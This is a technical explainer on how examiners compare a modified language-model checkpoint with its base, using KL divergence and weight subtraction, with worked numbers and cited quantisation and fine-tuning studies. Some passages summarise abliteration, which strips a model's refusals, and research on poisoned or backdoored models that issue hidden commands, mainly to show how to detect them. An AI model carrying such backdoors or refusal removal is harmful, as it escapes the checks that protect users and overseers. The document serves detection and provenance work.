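# Comparing modified language models with their base: KL divergence and weight differences

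## Base models, modified versions and the questions a comparison can answer

A large language model predicts text using numbers called weights, which hold nearly everything it has learned. Alibaba, Meta, Google and other companies publish the weights of some of their models, and other people download them, change them and upload the modified versions. The model they start from is the base model, even if its maker had already trained it to follow instructions, and the changed copy is a variant. Anyone who has both can measure how much the output probabilities changed, usually with KL divergence, or subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference.

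Many variants are on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Hugging Face (2026) reported more than 2 million public models in March. By August, the company had counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Constellation Research, which quotes the company's report, gives a rate of 180 to 210 new derivatives a day. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, according to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Different definitions may explain part of the gap. In March, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag.

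Uploaders can name the parent in a model card, the page that describes the model, but often they don't. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that over half of the models on Hugging Face had no card and that fewer than 30% named a parent, but *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. A card may also name a distant ancestor. From a hand check of 500 cards, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones gave the immediate parent. Cisco, in announcing its own tool for tracing where models come from, warns that a card can also be false.

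In an invented case, an account with no history uploads a checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) to a public repository, with a configuration file but no model card. An examiner at a company that would like to use the checkpoint suspects that it is a variant of a well-known model, Base A, and downloads both. Base A becomes the examiner's reference, the checkpoint that stands in for the base in the comparison, but the uploaded checkpoint may have been made from a different model.

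### From weights to probabilities

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer holds several weight matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying a vector by a matrix gives a new vector. Each new entry is a weighted sum of the old entries, with weights from one row of the matrix.

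Almost all current language models use some form of the transformer, a design that dates from June 2017, according to Hugging Face's *How do Transformers work?*. A transformer layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward part (often called the "MLP"), which works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the token's vector. Every weight can be identified by its layer, matrix, row and column, for example layer 14, attention output matrix, row 200, column 31.

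At the top of the stack a last matrix converts the vector into a score z for every token in the vocabulary, which may have more than 100,000 entries. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

After "The capital of France is", a model might give a probability of 0.95 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.05 over all other tokens. The software that runs the model draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A reader sees only the drawn tokens, but the probabilities contain much more information, including how likely the model was to write something else.

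Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes an architecture as a model's skeleton and a checkpoint as the weights for that skeleton. Two checkpoints share an architecture if they have the same number of layers and matrices of the same shapes, connected in the same way. Each matrix in one checkpoint then has a counterpart in the other, so a researcher can subtract one matrix from the other.

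A shared architecture is weak evidence of shared origin. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral build from the same components, and as Cisco notes, a configuration file cannot show whether somebody copied the weights or trained new ones. OpenLLaMA, for example, is an independent reproduction of Meta's Llama design. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.089 between OpenLLaMA and Llama-2 7B, on a scale where identical weights score 1. If the unlabelled checkpoint's configuration file matches Base A's, the examiner can subtract one set of weights from the other but still has little evidence that the checkpoint came from Base A.

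### How people make variants

An undated Hugging Face table counts 134,553 Qwen derivatives: 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tuned models, 9,564 quantised copies and 1,761 others. It shows zero merged models for every organisation listed, which must be a gap in the counting, because *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) describes merges within a single Qwen family of 143 models.

Full fine-tuning continues the base model's training and can change every weight. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example texts, and training raises the probability of each next token in them. Preference-based training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model grades them, and training makes high-scoring answers more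 probable.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, giving W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A with an inner dimension of 16 together have 131,072, under 1% as many. The developer can publish the adapter as a small separate file or merge it into W, which produces a checkpoint that looks like any other. Supervised, preference-based and reinforcement training can all use adapters.

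Merging combines the weights of two or more models without training. The models have the same architecture and are usually variants of one base. The simplest method averages each weight across the models.

Quantisation makes the file smaller by storing each weight in fewer bits. When a publisher goes from 16 bits per weight to 4, each small block of weights can contain only 16 distinct values, so the publisher rounds every weight to one of them. Nearly all the weights change slightly, but the publisher hopes the model's behaviour stays the same.

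Directional ablation alters selected weight matrices so that they can no longer add anything to the running vector along one chosen direction. Its best-known use, called abliteration, targets a model's tendency to refuse requests. Abliterated checkpoints appear within days of a major model release, according to *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026), a paper on how to detect them.

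A sparse direct edit changes a small number of chosen weights and leaves the rest unchanged. It can also add refusals. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) reports that edits to selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised its refusal rate on hateful and criminal prompts to between 82% and 95%. The rate on hateful prompts was 49% before the edits. The edited model wrongly refused at most 8% of harmless prompts.

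People also modify models that have already been modified. Laufer and Kleinberg's team traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. IBM's own model had 18 direct children, 5 fine-tuned and 13 quantised, and only two of the 18 had descendants. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats such a family as a tree in which every model except the root has exactly one parent, and assumes that no generation is missing. But a merged model has more than one parent, and nobody can be sure that a public repository includes every generation. The unlabelled checkpoint could be a quantised merge of two fine-tuned models that nobody ever uploaded. Subtracting Base A would then give the sum of the changes from all those steps, without showing how much each step contributed.

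### Five questions about one checkpoint

The examiner's colleagues will probably ask "what is this thing?", which combines at least five questions: whether the checkpoint descends from Base A, how far it has moved from that base, how someone modified it, why they did so, and how it behaves now. Evidence on one question often bears on the next but seldom settles it.

Suppose the examiner subtracts Base A and finds that almost every weight agrees to within about one percent. Independently trained models do not agree this closely, so the modified model almost certainly descends from Base A (lineage tests exist for harder cases). But the examiner learns very little from descent alone about what changed. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B with its Instruct version on four weight-based measures of lineage, and the pair scored between 0.998 and 1.000 on all of them. Yet anyone using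 the two models would notice a large difference, because Qwen2.5-7B continues whatever text it receives, while the Instruct version answers questions and follows instructions.

Similar outputs are weaker evidence than similar weights that one model was derived from another. *TokenPrint* (2026) measured how much more alike two models' outputs are than would be expected if the models were unrelated. GPT-NeoX-20B, which came from a separate project, scored 0.43 against the Pythia models, the same as the Pythia models score against one another. RWKV-4-Pile, which is not a transformer, also scored 0.43. These models were all trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so someone comparing only outputs could easily mistake shared training data for shared descent.

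The distance between two models is easy to compute but hard to interpret. If the unlabelled checkpoint differs from Base A by 1% of the size of the original weights, that figure alone doesn't show whether the change is large. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors that make a model issue hidden commands to other software, notes that fine-tuning always shifts the weights, so "movement alone means nothing". Its experiments therefore compare each poisoned model with a harmless one, made with the same recipe and the same data minus the poisoned half. The poisoned model had moved further from the base at both sizes tested. This result is useful to someone who knows the recipe, but the examiner of an unlabelled checkpoint doesn't know it and has no harmless version to compare against.

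The shape of the weight difference is better evidence of how a model was modified than its size. If nearly all of the change in each altered matrix lies along one direction, the examiner can reasonably suspect a low-rank edit, because rounding errors from quantisation would not normally produce that pattern. But the weights alone do not show what the edit does. Hurtado measures this concentration and reports that it responds to any low-rank edit and cannot distinguish removing refusals from adding them. To separate the two, Hurtado also has to run the model and examine its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts.

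A modified model's weights give at best indirect evidence of why someone modified it. Some of that evidence concerns the training data. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) used the weights to select texts from a large collection, and training on those texts produced a model that in some cases came close to the published one. The selected texts are substitutes for the original data, and the paper leaves open how much of the original anyone can recover. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) predicts the mix of training texts from the weights of small transformers, under controlled conditions. Even a perfect list of the training data would leave some doubt about the developer's purpose, since a developer who trains on medical dialogues may weaken a model's refusals without meaning to.

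To learn how a checkpoint behaves, the examiner has to run it, and ordinary tests may not be enough. In *SilentCall*, the poisoned and harmless models scored alike on standard evaluations. Reading the weights does not yet make up for what such tests miss. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave AI models the weights of small language models as plain text, but no way to run code, and asked them to find the malicious one. The strongest, Astra, identified a model poisoned throughout its training in all 10 runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in 7 of 10. Astra and the others could often tell which model was suspicious but not what it did.

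We also can't tell from a model's behaviour alone how it was modified. If the unlabelled checkpoint refuses far more requests than Base A, the cause could be supervised fine-tuning, an adapter or a sparse edit to a few neurons.

### What the examiner has to hold

An examiner who has both sets of weights can subtract one from the other and run both models, so every comparison is possible. Having only the variant's weights is much more limiting. *Watch the Weights* (2025) looks for backdoors by splitting the weight difference into its main directions, and it found the backdoors in all five models of one test set. Without subtracting the base, it still detected two of the five perfectly but did no better than chance on another. Comparing weights directly also requires the hidden units to be in the same order in both models. A transformer's hidden units can be reordered without changing its outputs,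 and when *Training Leaves Traces* shuffled them in known variants, direct comparison lost about 95% of its signal.

An examiner who has both models' output probabilities but not their weights can measure how far the variant's predictions have moved from the base's on a chosen set of prompts. The architectures can differ, but a token-by-token comparison requires a common vocabulary. Outputs can also be evidence that one model descends from another, if the examiner has a baseline to judge them against. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) sends random prompts to a suspected parent and child and tests whether their outputs agree more often than the child's agree with those of unrelated control models. Comparing outputs does not show where in the model the change was made, and it reveals little about the change's form.

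Sampled text is the hardest material to work with. Someone who uses Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor built partly on the open model Kimi 2.5, sees only the text it writes, not its weights or probabilities. An examiner with only text has to estimate probabilities by counting responses, which takes many samples when a response is rare. For a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand response at least once, the examiner needs about 3,000 samples from the same prompt. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers exact statistical tests of whether a text came from a given model or its descendants. These tests rely on the order in which the original developer fed in the training data, which few outsiders know, and they need either a large amount of text or the retraining of several language models.

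## KL divergence between the outputs of two models

Two models that have read the same text each assign a probability to every token that could come next. KL divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, condenses two such lists into one number. For each token, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, then average the logarithms using the first model's probabilities as weights:

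KL(P‖Q) = Σ_i p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens. Base A gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the unlabelled checkpoint gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first token contributes 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) = 0.1079, the second contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = −0.0811, and the third contributes 0. These sum to a KL(base‖variant) of 0.0268 nats, or 0.0387 bits. The sum is never negative, though individual terms can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

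The divergence can be read as evidence about which model produced a text. If Base A produces the tokens, each one shifts the log-odds towards Base A and away from the variant by 0.0268 on average. After 100 independent draws the total is about 2.7, which corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1. At this divergence, an observer needs roughly 100 tokens to tell which model produced the text.

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the size of a KL value is hard to interpret, and also uses a more intuitive measure, which adds up the smaller of the two models' probabilities for each token. In the example, the sum is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9, so the two models would produce the same token 90% of the time if their random draws were paired to match as often as possible. KL also limits the gap between the two models' probabilities for any token, which is at most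 √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Here the limit is 0.116 and the largest actual gap is 0.1, but the limit is often much looser.

### Why the direction matters

Reversing the order of the models gives a KL(variant‖base) of 0.0291 nats instead of 0.0268. The two values are close because the distributions are close. They differ more when one model often produces an output that the other almost never does.

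Suppose that, after some prompt, Base A starts its answer in English with probability 0.999 and in French with probability 0.001, while the variant picks each language half the time. KL(base‖variant) is then 0.69 nats and KL(variant‖base) is 2.76. If Base A's probability of French were one in a million, KL(base‖variant) would still be 0.69, but KL(variant‖base) would be 6.2. KL(base‖variant) barely reflects how unusual the new behaviour is, because it weights each token by its probability under the base. It is the larger of the two when the variant has almost stopped doing something that the base did half the time. KL(variant‖base) is therefore better for detecting added behaviour and KL(base‖variant) for detecting lost behaviour, and computing both takes little extra work.

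Researchers who study quantisation usually compute KL(original‖quantised), with the original model first. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses this order and notes that it penalises a quantised model for differences on the tokens to which the original gives high probability. In reinforcement learning, the usual penalty is KL(fine-tuned‖reference), with the modified model first, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) describes. Published values for quantised and fine-tuned models therefore often take the two models in opposite orders.

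Because of this asymmetry, KL is not a mathematical distance. It also violates the triangle inequality, which says that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Suppose a base model gives two outputs probabilities (0.5, 0.5), its child gives them (0.25, 0.75) and a grandchild gives them (0.1, 0.9). KL is 0.144 nats from base to child and 0.092 from child to grandchild, which add up to 0.236, but it is 0.511 from base to grandchild. Adding up the KL between successive generations of a model family therefore doesn't give the KL from the first model to the last.

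### From one token to whole texts

A model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the same holds for KL:

KL over whole texts = Σ_y P(y) × KL(P(next token | y) ‖ Q(next token | y))

Here y runs over all possible beginnings of a text, and P(y) is the probability that a text sampled from P begins with y. This amounts to sampling many texts from P, adding up the next-token KL at every position in each text, and averaging the totals.

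Whole-text values therefore grow with length. A variant that differs from its base by 0.02 nats per token differs by 10 nats over a 500-token answer. Amini and colleagues' main example compares GPT-2, a small model, before and after they tuned it to write positive film reviews, and has a KL of 6.76. That value covers a whole continuation and would be enormous for a single token. If the continuations were 50 tokens long, it would average about 0.14 per token.

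Many per-token values are computed on text that neither model wrote. The main measurement in Nikolić and colleagues uses Wikipedia articles, in windows of 512 tokens. It measures how differently the models predict encyclopedia text, which may have little to do with how differently they answer questions. In a second version, the original model writes an answer to each prompt, both models read the prompt and answer, and only the positions in the answer count. This version follows the formula above, except that it divides by the number of tokens.

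Measuring only the first token after the prompt takes even less compute. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) compares quantised models with their originals this way, using the full vocabulary at that position. For a multiple-choice question that a model answers with one letter, the first token is the whole answer. When a model answers directly, the first word can also matter more than the rest, but a change from "Yes" to "No" would barely affect an average over 300 tokens.

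When a model reasons before it answers, its first token is usually a fixed marker or a stock word such as "Okay". If Base A gives this opening a probability of 0.999 and the variant gives it 0.998, the first-token KL is 0.0003 nats, even if the two models reach opposite conclusions 400 tokens later. Scoring only the final answer doesn't fully solve the problem, because both models may well agree on the conclusion when given Base A's reasoning, even though the variant would have reasoned differently by itself. The examiner has to include the reasoning tokens, preferably with their KL averaged separately.

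### Exact sums and estimates from samples

Someone with both models can compute KL exactly at one position by summing over the whole vocabulary, but cannot do this over whole texts because there are infinitely many of them. The standard substitute is a Monte Carlo estimate, which averages ln(P/Q) over texts sampled from P. This estimate is right on average but noisy. In the three-token example, a single draw gives +0.154 with probability 0.7, −0.405 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.1. The true value is 0.0268 and the standard deviation of a draw is 0.22, so reducing the standard error to a tenth of the true value takes about 6,800 draws. With only a few draws, the estimate will often be negative.

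Many reinforcement-learning libraries add Q/P − 1 to each logarithm, a correction John Schulman proposed in 2020. The added term averages to zero, and the corrected value can't be negative. In the three-token example, the correction reduces the standard deviation of a draw from 0.22 to 0.034.

The corrected estimate did much worse in Amini and colleagues' experiment, where the models differed more. They took 512 prompts of two to eight tokens from film reviews and sampled 4,000 continuations of each from the tuned GPT-2. With one sample per prompt, the plain estimate was 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, and the corrected estimate was 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The tuned model occasionally wrote a negative review, and Q/P became huge because the earlier model gave that review a far higher probability.

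Their own estimator also uses texts sampled from P, but at each position it replaces the log-ratio of the token P drew with the exact KL over the vocabulary (a technique called Rao-Blackwellization). The result is still right on average, is never negative and provably has no more variance than the plain estimate. In the experiment, the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11. The extra computation is small because the models produce all the probabilities anyway. Someone who has both sets of weights has little reason to use a different estimator, since the only sampling error left comes from which texts P happened to write.

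Storage is a more practical obstacle. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and Nikolić and colleagues estimate that storing its full distribution takes about 485 kilobytes per position, or roughly 500 gigabytes for a million positions. Storing only the 60 most probable tokens takes 480 bytes per position, but some of the base's top tokens may then be missing from the variant's list. Nikolić and colleagues assign such tokens a fixed log-probability of −10, since the KL would otherwise be infinite. The probabilities in each truncated list also need to be rescaled to add up to one, or the computed KL can be negative. For example, if the base gives its top token 0.7, the variant gives it 0.8 and everything else is left out, the result is −0.09.

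Rounding can make the computed KL wrong when two distributions are close. KL shrinks with the square of the difference, so probabilities that differ by about 1% give a value of about 0.00005, while the rounding error in the 16-bit format FP16 is about 0.0005. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in PyTorch, the software library that most researchers use. They compared Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with an 8-bit copy made by GPTQ, a common quantisation method. In FP16, PyTorch's standard KL function gave an average that was 19% too low, with negative values at 30% of the tokens. With one common setting, it returned exactly zero. For 4-bit copies, whose true KL is much larger, the error was 0.1% or less. In 32-bit arithmetic, the averages for the 8-bit copies were correct too. The researchers recommend computing KL directly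 from the models' raw scores instead of from rounded probabilities. The usual advice, to set negative values to zero, hides the error without correcting it.

### Averages over prompts

Whatever the estimator, the examiner ends up with one value per prompt and has to summarise them. Here are three invented variants, each tested on the same 100 prompts, with values in nats per token:

| Variant | Values on the 100 prompts | Mean | Median | Maximum |
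|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.13 on every prompt | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.01 on 97 prompts, 4 on three | 0.13 | 0.01 | 4 |
| C | 0.01 on 99 prompts, 12 on one | 0.13 | 0.01 | 12 |

Variant A has changed a little everywhere, as a quantised model might. Variant B behaves almost exactly like the base except on three prompts, where its behaviour is completely different. Their means are equal, but A's median is thirteen times B's, which makes B look closer to the base. The maximum reveals B's change, but it depends on a single prompt and tends to rise as the examiner adds more. Variant C might have changed in an important way, or one of its prompts might contain a formatting error. Publishing the mean, median and maximum is useful, as is reading the prompts with the highest values.

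The mean KL per token also depends on whether the average is taken over tokens or over answers. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens at 1 nat each and another has 990 tokens at 0.01 nats each. Averaging over all tokens gives 0.02, while averaging within each answer first and then across the two answers gives 0.5. Both are legitimate values of "mean KL per token", though they differ by a factor of 25.

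### What counts as large

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single value means little without others to compare it with. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) set out to provide comparison values for many kinds of model pair in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*.

The "model map" of Oyama and colleagues (2025) places 1,018 language models in a common space. For each model, the researchers record the log-probability it assigns to each of the same 10,000 passages from the Pile, which average 972 bytes. These 10,000 numbers are the model's log-likelihood vector. The researchers then subtract each model's own average from its vector, and each passage's average over all models. In the resulting space, the squared distance between two models, divided by twice the number of passages, approximates their KL divergence. Because the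 method scores whole passages, it works even for models that split text into different tokens. Dividing by passage length gives a result in bits per byte.

Let f be the difference between two models' log-likelihoods for a text, ln P − ln Q. When texts are sampled from P, the average of e^(−f) is exactly 1, because it is the average of Q/P. Expanding this for small f shows that the mean of f, which is the KL divergence, is about half the variance of f. In the three-token example, half the variance is 0.0244, reasonably close to the exact KL divergence of 0.0268. This estimate measures how much the log-likelihood difference varies from passage to passage, so it would be zero if a variant's log-likelihood were lower by exactly the same amount on every passage.

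Kishino and colleagues applied it to training checkpoints of the Pythia models, to the 50 most downloaded models on the map before and after quantisation, and to 66 pairs of a fine-tuned model and its base, which they identified through Hugging Face. In bits per byte they found:

| Pair of models | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, late in training | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
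| Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, early in training | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| Same model trained from different random seeds | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.007 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Before and after 8-bit quantisation | 0.44 | 0.80 | 1.9 |
| Before and after 4-bit quantisation | 0.49 | 0.91 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned model and its base | 0.40 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Random pair of the same type, such as Llama 2 | 0.95 | 2.8 | 6.4 |
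| Random pair of any type | 2.2 | 5.3 | 8.8 |

For comparison, they estimate the entropy of the passages, the unpredictability that remains even for a very good model, at about 0.71 bits per byte. A random pair of models therefore differs by about three times the text's entropy, while a fine-tuned model and its base typically differ by a little over half of it.

If we take the table at face value, we can't distinguish fine-tuning from quantisation by the size of the divergence. The medians for fine-tuning, 8-bit quantisation and 4-bit quantisation are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.49, while the standard deviations are several times larger. An examiner who measured 0.45 bits per byte between Base A and the unlabelled checkpoint couldn't tell from that which of the three had happened.

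But some of the values look odd. Going from 16 bits per weight to 8 is supposed to be nearly harmless, yet here it changes a model's predictions slightly more than fine-tuning does, and almost four times as much as retraining the model from a different random seed. Going from 8 bits to 4 changes them hardly any further. The paper also describes the quantisation results as low in variance, but their standard deviation is more than four times the median, so a few of the 50 models must be very far from the rest.

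### A direct check on quantised models

We can test the quantisation values against results from Yang and colleagues, because they computed KL(original‖quantised) over the full vocabulary. They ran Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and six quantised copies on 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text. The divergence was 0.00045 and 0.0018 nats per token for the two 8-bit copies, 0.10 to 0.16 for the three 4-bit copies, and 0.99 for the 3-bit copy.

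Kishino and colleagues' values are in bits per byte, so we convert them to nats per token for comparison. A token of English text is roughly four bytes long, so their medians of 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit quantisation and 0.49 for 4-bit are about 1.2 and 1.4 nats per token. The 8-bit median is between about 700 and 2,700 times the direct values, and the 4-bit median is about 9 to 13 times. Going from 8 bits to 4 raises the divergence by about a tenth in Kishino and colleagues' paper and by a factor of at least 57 in the other paper.

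A separate measurement, perplexity, supports the small KL values. Perplexity is the exponential of a model's average loss per token, and that loss should rise by roughly the KL divergence if the model moves away from the distribution that the text came from. The original Qwen model had a perplexity of 11.66 and the worse of the 8-bit copies had 11.68, so the loss rose by about 0.0017 nats per token, close to the measured KL divergence of 0.0018. A real KL divergence of 1.2 nats per token would have raised the perplexity to about 40.

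Nikolić and colleagues give further support on larger models. Of 28 quantised copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 17 had a KL divergence from the original of at most 0.064 per token. Nearly all of the copies must use fewer than 8 bits, since the largest has 6.14 bits per weight. Several of the team work at ByteShape, a company whose quantised models were in the test, but that gives them no obvious reason to understate the divergence of every model.

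Some of the disagreement could come from the choice of models, texts and quantisation methods. Kishino and colleagues cite two methods, LLM.int8() and QLoRA, that Yang and colleagues didn't test. But these choices seem unlikely to account for a factor of 700.

The estimator is a more likely cause. It assumes that the log-likelihood differences are small, or at least normally distributed, and that one of the models generated the texts. These assumptions may not hold for passages from the Pile. A value of 0.44 bits per byte implies that the difference between the two models varies by about 24 nats from passage to passage, which is not small. Differences shared by all the tokens in a passage also inflate the variance. Suppose quantisation lowers a model's log-likelihood slightly more on some passages than on others, with a standard deviation of s nats per token. Over a passage of n tokens these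 reductions add up, and the estimate per token becomes n × s²/2. With 243 tokens per passage, s = 0.1 is enough to produce the 1.2 nats.

One of Kishino and colleagues' own findings is consistent with this. They compared the changes that 8-bit quantisation makes to different models' log-likelihood vectors and found that the changes pointed in similar directions. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.98 among eight Llama 2 models and 0.67 among models from all families. They conclude that quantisation has a structured effect on models. Such an effect would inflate a variance, but whether it explains the whole gap remains open.

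Kishino and colleagues checked the estimate on a second random sample of 10,000 passages, and the new values correlated with the old at 0.99. The check used training checkpoints of a single small model, and an error that inflates all values alike would not change the correlation.

So the claim that the size of the divergence can't separate fine-tuning from quantisation is too strong. A good 8-bit copy diverges from the original by around 0.001 nats per token, which may be well below the divergence of most fine-tuned models. A tiny value doesn't prove quantisation, though, because fine-tuning for a single step can also produce one. At 4 bits and below, quantised copies range from 0.1 to about 1 nat per token, and many fine-tuned models probably fall in that range too. The amount of overlap is uncertain because the 0.40 for fine-tuned pairs comes from the same estimator and could also be inflated.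 Measuring those 66 pairs over the full vocabulary would show how much the ranges overlap.

A divergence can also be too small to distinguish from numerical error. Yang and colleagues ran the same model in two ways that should be equivalent, once over the whole text and once token by token with stored intermediate results. In BF16, the 16-bit format in which many models are published, the two runs differed by 0.0011 nats per token, about as much as an 8-bit copy differs from its original. In FP16, they differed by only 0.00002. The examiner would be wise to measure Base A against itself before interpreting a divergence of 0.001.

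A KL above the floor can still be too small to matter in use. Nikolić and colleagues ran coding, mathematics, tool-use and instruction-following benchmarks on their Qwen copies and on 41 copies of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. Across all the copies, those with a higher KL tended to score lower, with rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral. Among the copies closest to the originals, with a KL up to 0.064 for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24. Neither was distinguishable from chance, though each group had only 16 or 17 models. They chose these cut-offs after seeing the results and warn against using them for other models. A small average KL can also hide a rare but serious change.

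### When two published values are comparable

It's easy to compare published values that have nothing to do with each other. The 0.136 nats per token that Yang and colleagues report for a 4-bit copy looks about the same as the 0.12 bits per byte that Kishino and colleagues report between random seeds. At four bytes per token, however, 0.136 nats is only 0.05 bits per byte, and the two numbers come from different estimators as well. Before comparing two values, a reader should check that all of the following match:

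- The direction, meaning which model comes first.
- The unit: nats or bits, and per token, per byte or per response. Converting between tokens and bytes requires the average token length on that text, which differs between vocabularies and languages.
- The reference, including its number format. A value measured against an 8-bit copy of the base is not a value measured against the base.
- The texts, the prompt format and the length of context. It also matters whether the variant's maker used the same texts to tune it. Helcig, Killian and Alistarh (2026), in *SHq*, choose the settings of their quantisation method by minimising KL on one set of texts and report results on another. They disclose that some earlier design decisions relied on the first 50,000 tokens of the second set.
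- The positions that count: every token, the answer only or the first token only. For answers, it also matters which model wrote them, and whether the average includes the reasoning.
- The part of the vocabulary, and for truncated lists the rescaling and the treatment of missing tokens.
- The estimator and the numerical precision. Yang and colleagues found that with one PyTorch setting in FP16, the reported KL of an 8-bit copy ranged from zero to 58% of the true value, depending only on how many positions they processed at once.
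- The summary, whether mean, median or a percentile, and whether each token or each prompt counts equally.

Few publications state all of this. Rankings within a single study are more reliable than the values themselves. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, 14 different measures, including averages, medians, longer contexts and truncated lists, all had nearly the same correlation with benchmark scores. An examiner who has the weights can avoid most of the problem by downloading a few variants of Base A with known histories and measuring them with the same script and prompts as the unlabelled checkpoint.

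## Measuring the difference between two sets of weights

Comparing weights requires no prompts, so the result doesn't depend on which texts the examiner chose, but it does depend on how the two files store their numbers and how the examiner summarises billions of small differences. The examiner compares the files one tensor at a time. A tensor is a named array of weights in the file, such as the attention output matrix of layer 14.

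### Matching the tensors

The examiner first lists the names and shapes of the tensors in both files and pairs up those that match. Any unmatched tensor needs an explanation, which is often mundane. *Gemma 4 12B Unified*, an August 2026 report from Abliterlitics, an open-source toolkit for comparing abliterated models, compares twelve variants of a Google model with their base. One variant took up 25.93 GB, against 23.92 GB for the base, because its file contained two identical copies of one matrix. Gemma uses this single matrix both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn the last vector into scores, an arrangement called tied embeddings. The matrix has 262,144 rows of 3,840 numbers at two bytes each, or 2.01 GB, which accounts for the whole difference.

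Another variant came in five files instead of one. A third used outdated tensor names, and the software could load it only after someone renamed ten tensors. Six had faulty configuration files. None of this changes the weights, but a script that compares file sizes or checksums would report a difference every time, and a script that matches tensors by name would report some as missing.

Other mismatches reflect real changes. If a developer adds tokens to the vocabulary, the embedding matrix gains rows, but the examiner can still subtract the rows that both models have. A separate adapter file holds only the thin matrices B and A, so the examiner can get the weight difference directly by multiplying them and applying the adapter's scaling factor. With a quantised file, the examiner has to convert the compressed values back to ordinary numbers before subtracting.

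### Subtracting and counting

For each pair of tensors, the weight difference is

ΔW = W_variant − W_reference

The examiner should compute ΔW in 32-bit arithmetic so that the subtraction adds almost no rounding error. The calculation also requires both models to keep their hidden units in the same order. If every entry of ΔW is zero, the tensor is unchanged. In the Gemma comparison, the variants differed from the base in between 12 and 620 of the model's 666 tensors. A tensor counts as changed if even one entry differs, so these counts show how widely the edits were spread across the model but not how large they were.

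Counting the changed entries in each tensor gives more detail, but the result depends heavily on the number format. Most current models come in BF16, which has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. It covers a wide range of magnitudes but has only 128 values between consecutive powers of two, so neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart.

Suppose a weight in Base A is 0.02002, which is one of the values BF16 can store (rounded here to five decimal places). If fine-tuning adds 0.00005, the nearest BF16 value is still 0.02002, and the change is lost when the developer saves the model. If fine-tuning adds 0.00007, the saved weight becomes 0.02014, and the measured change is almost twice the real one. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) gives a general rule: BF16 loses every update smaller than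 1/512 of the weight and some updates up to twice that size. An update that changes a small weight can therefore be lost on a larger one. For example, an update of 0.00001 can alter a weight of 0.003, but no weight above about 0.004.

The timing of the rounding also matters. Many developers keep a 32-bit copy of the weights during training and round only the copy they publish, so tiny steps can add up until they reach the next BF16 value. If the only copy is in BF16, any step too small to change the rounded value is lost. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) describes a first round of experiments that went wrong in this way, with 77–98% of the weights never changing. Singh looked at 40 published fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a robot-control model whose standard training recipe keeps most weights in BF16 only. In the median fine-tune, 22% of the sampled weights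 were still identical to the base. Coincidence explains almost none of these matches, since a model trained from scratch matched the base at only 0.1% of weights.

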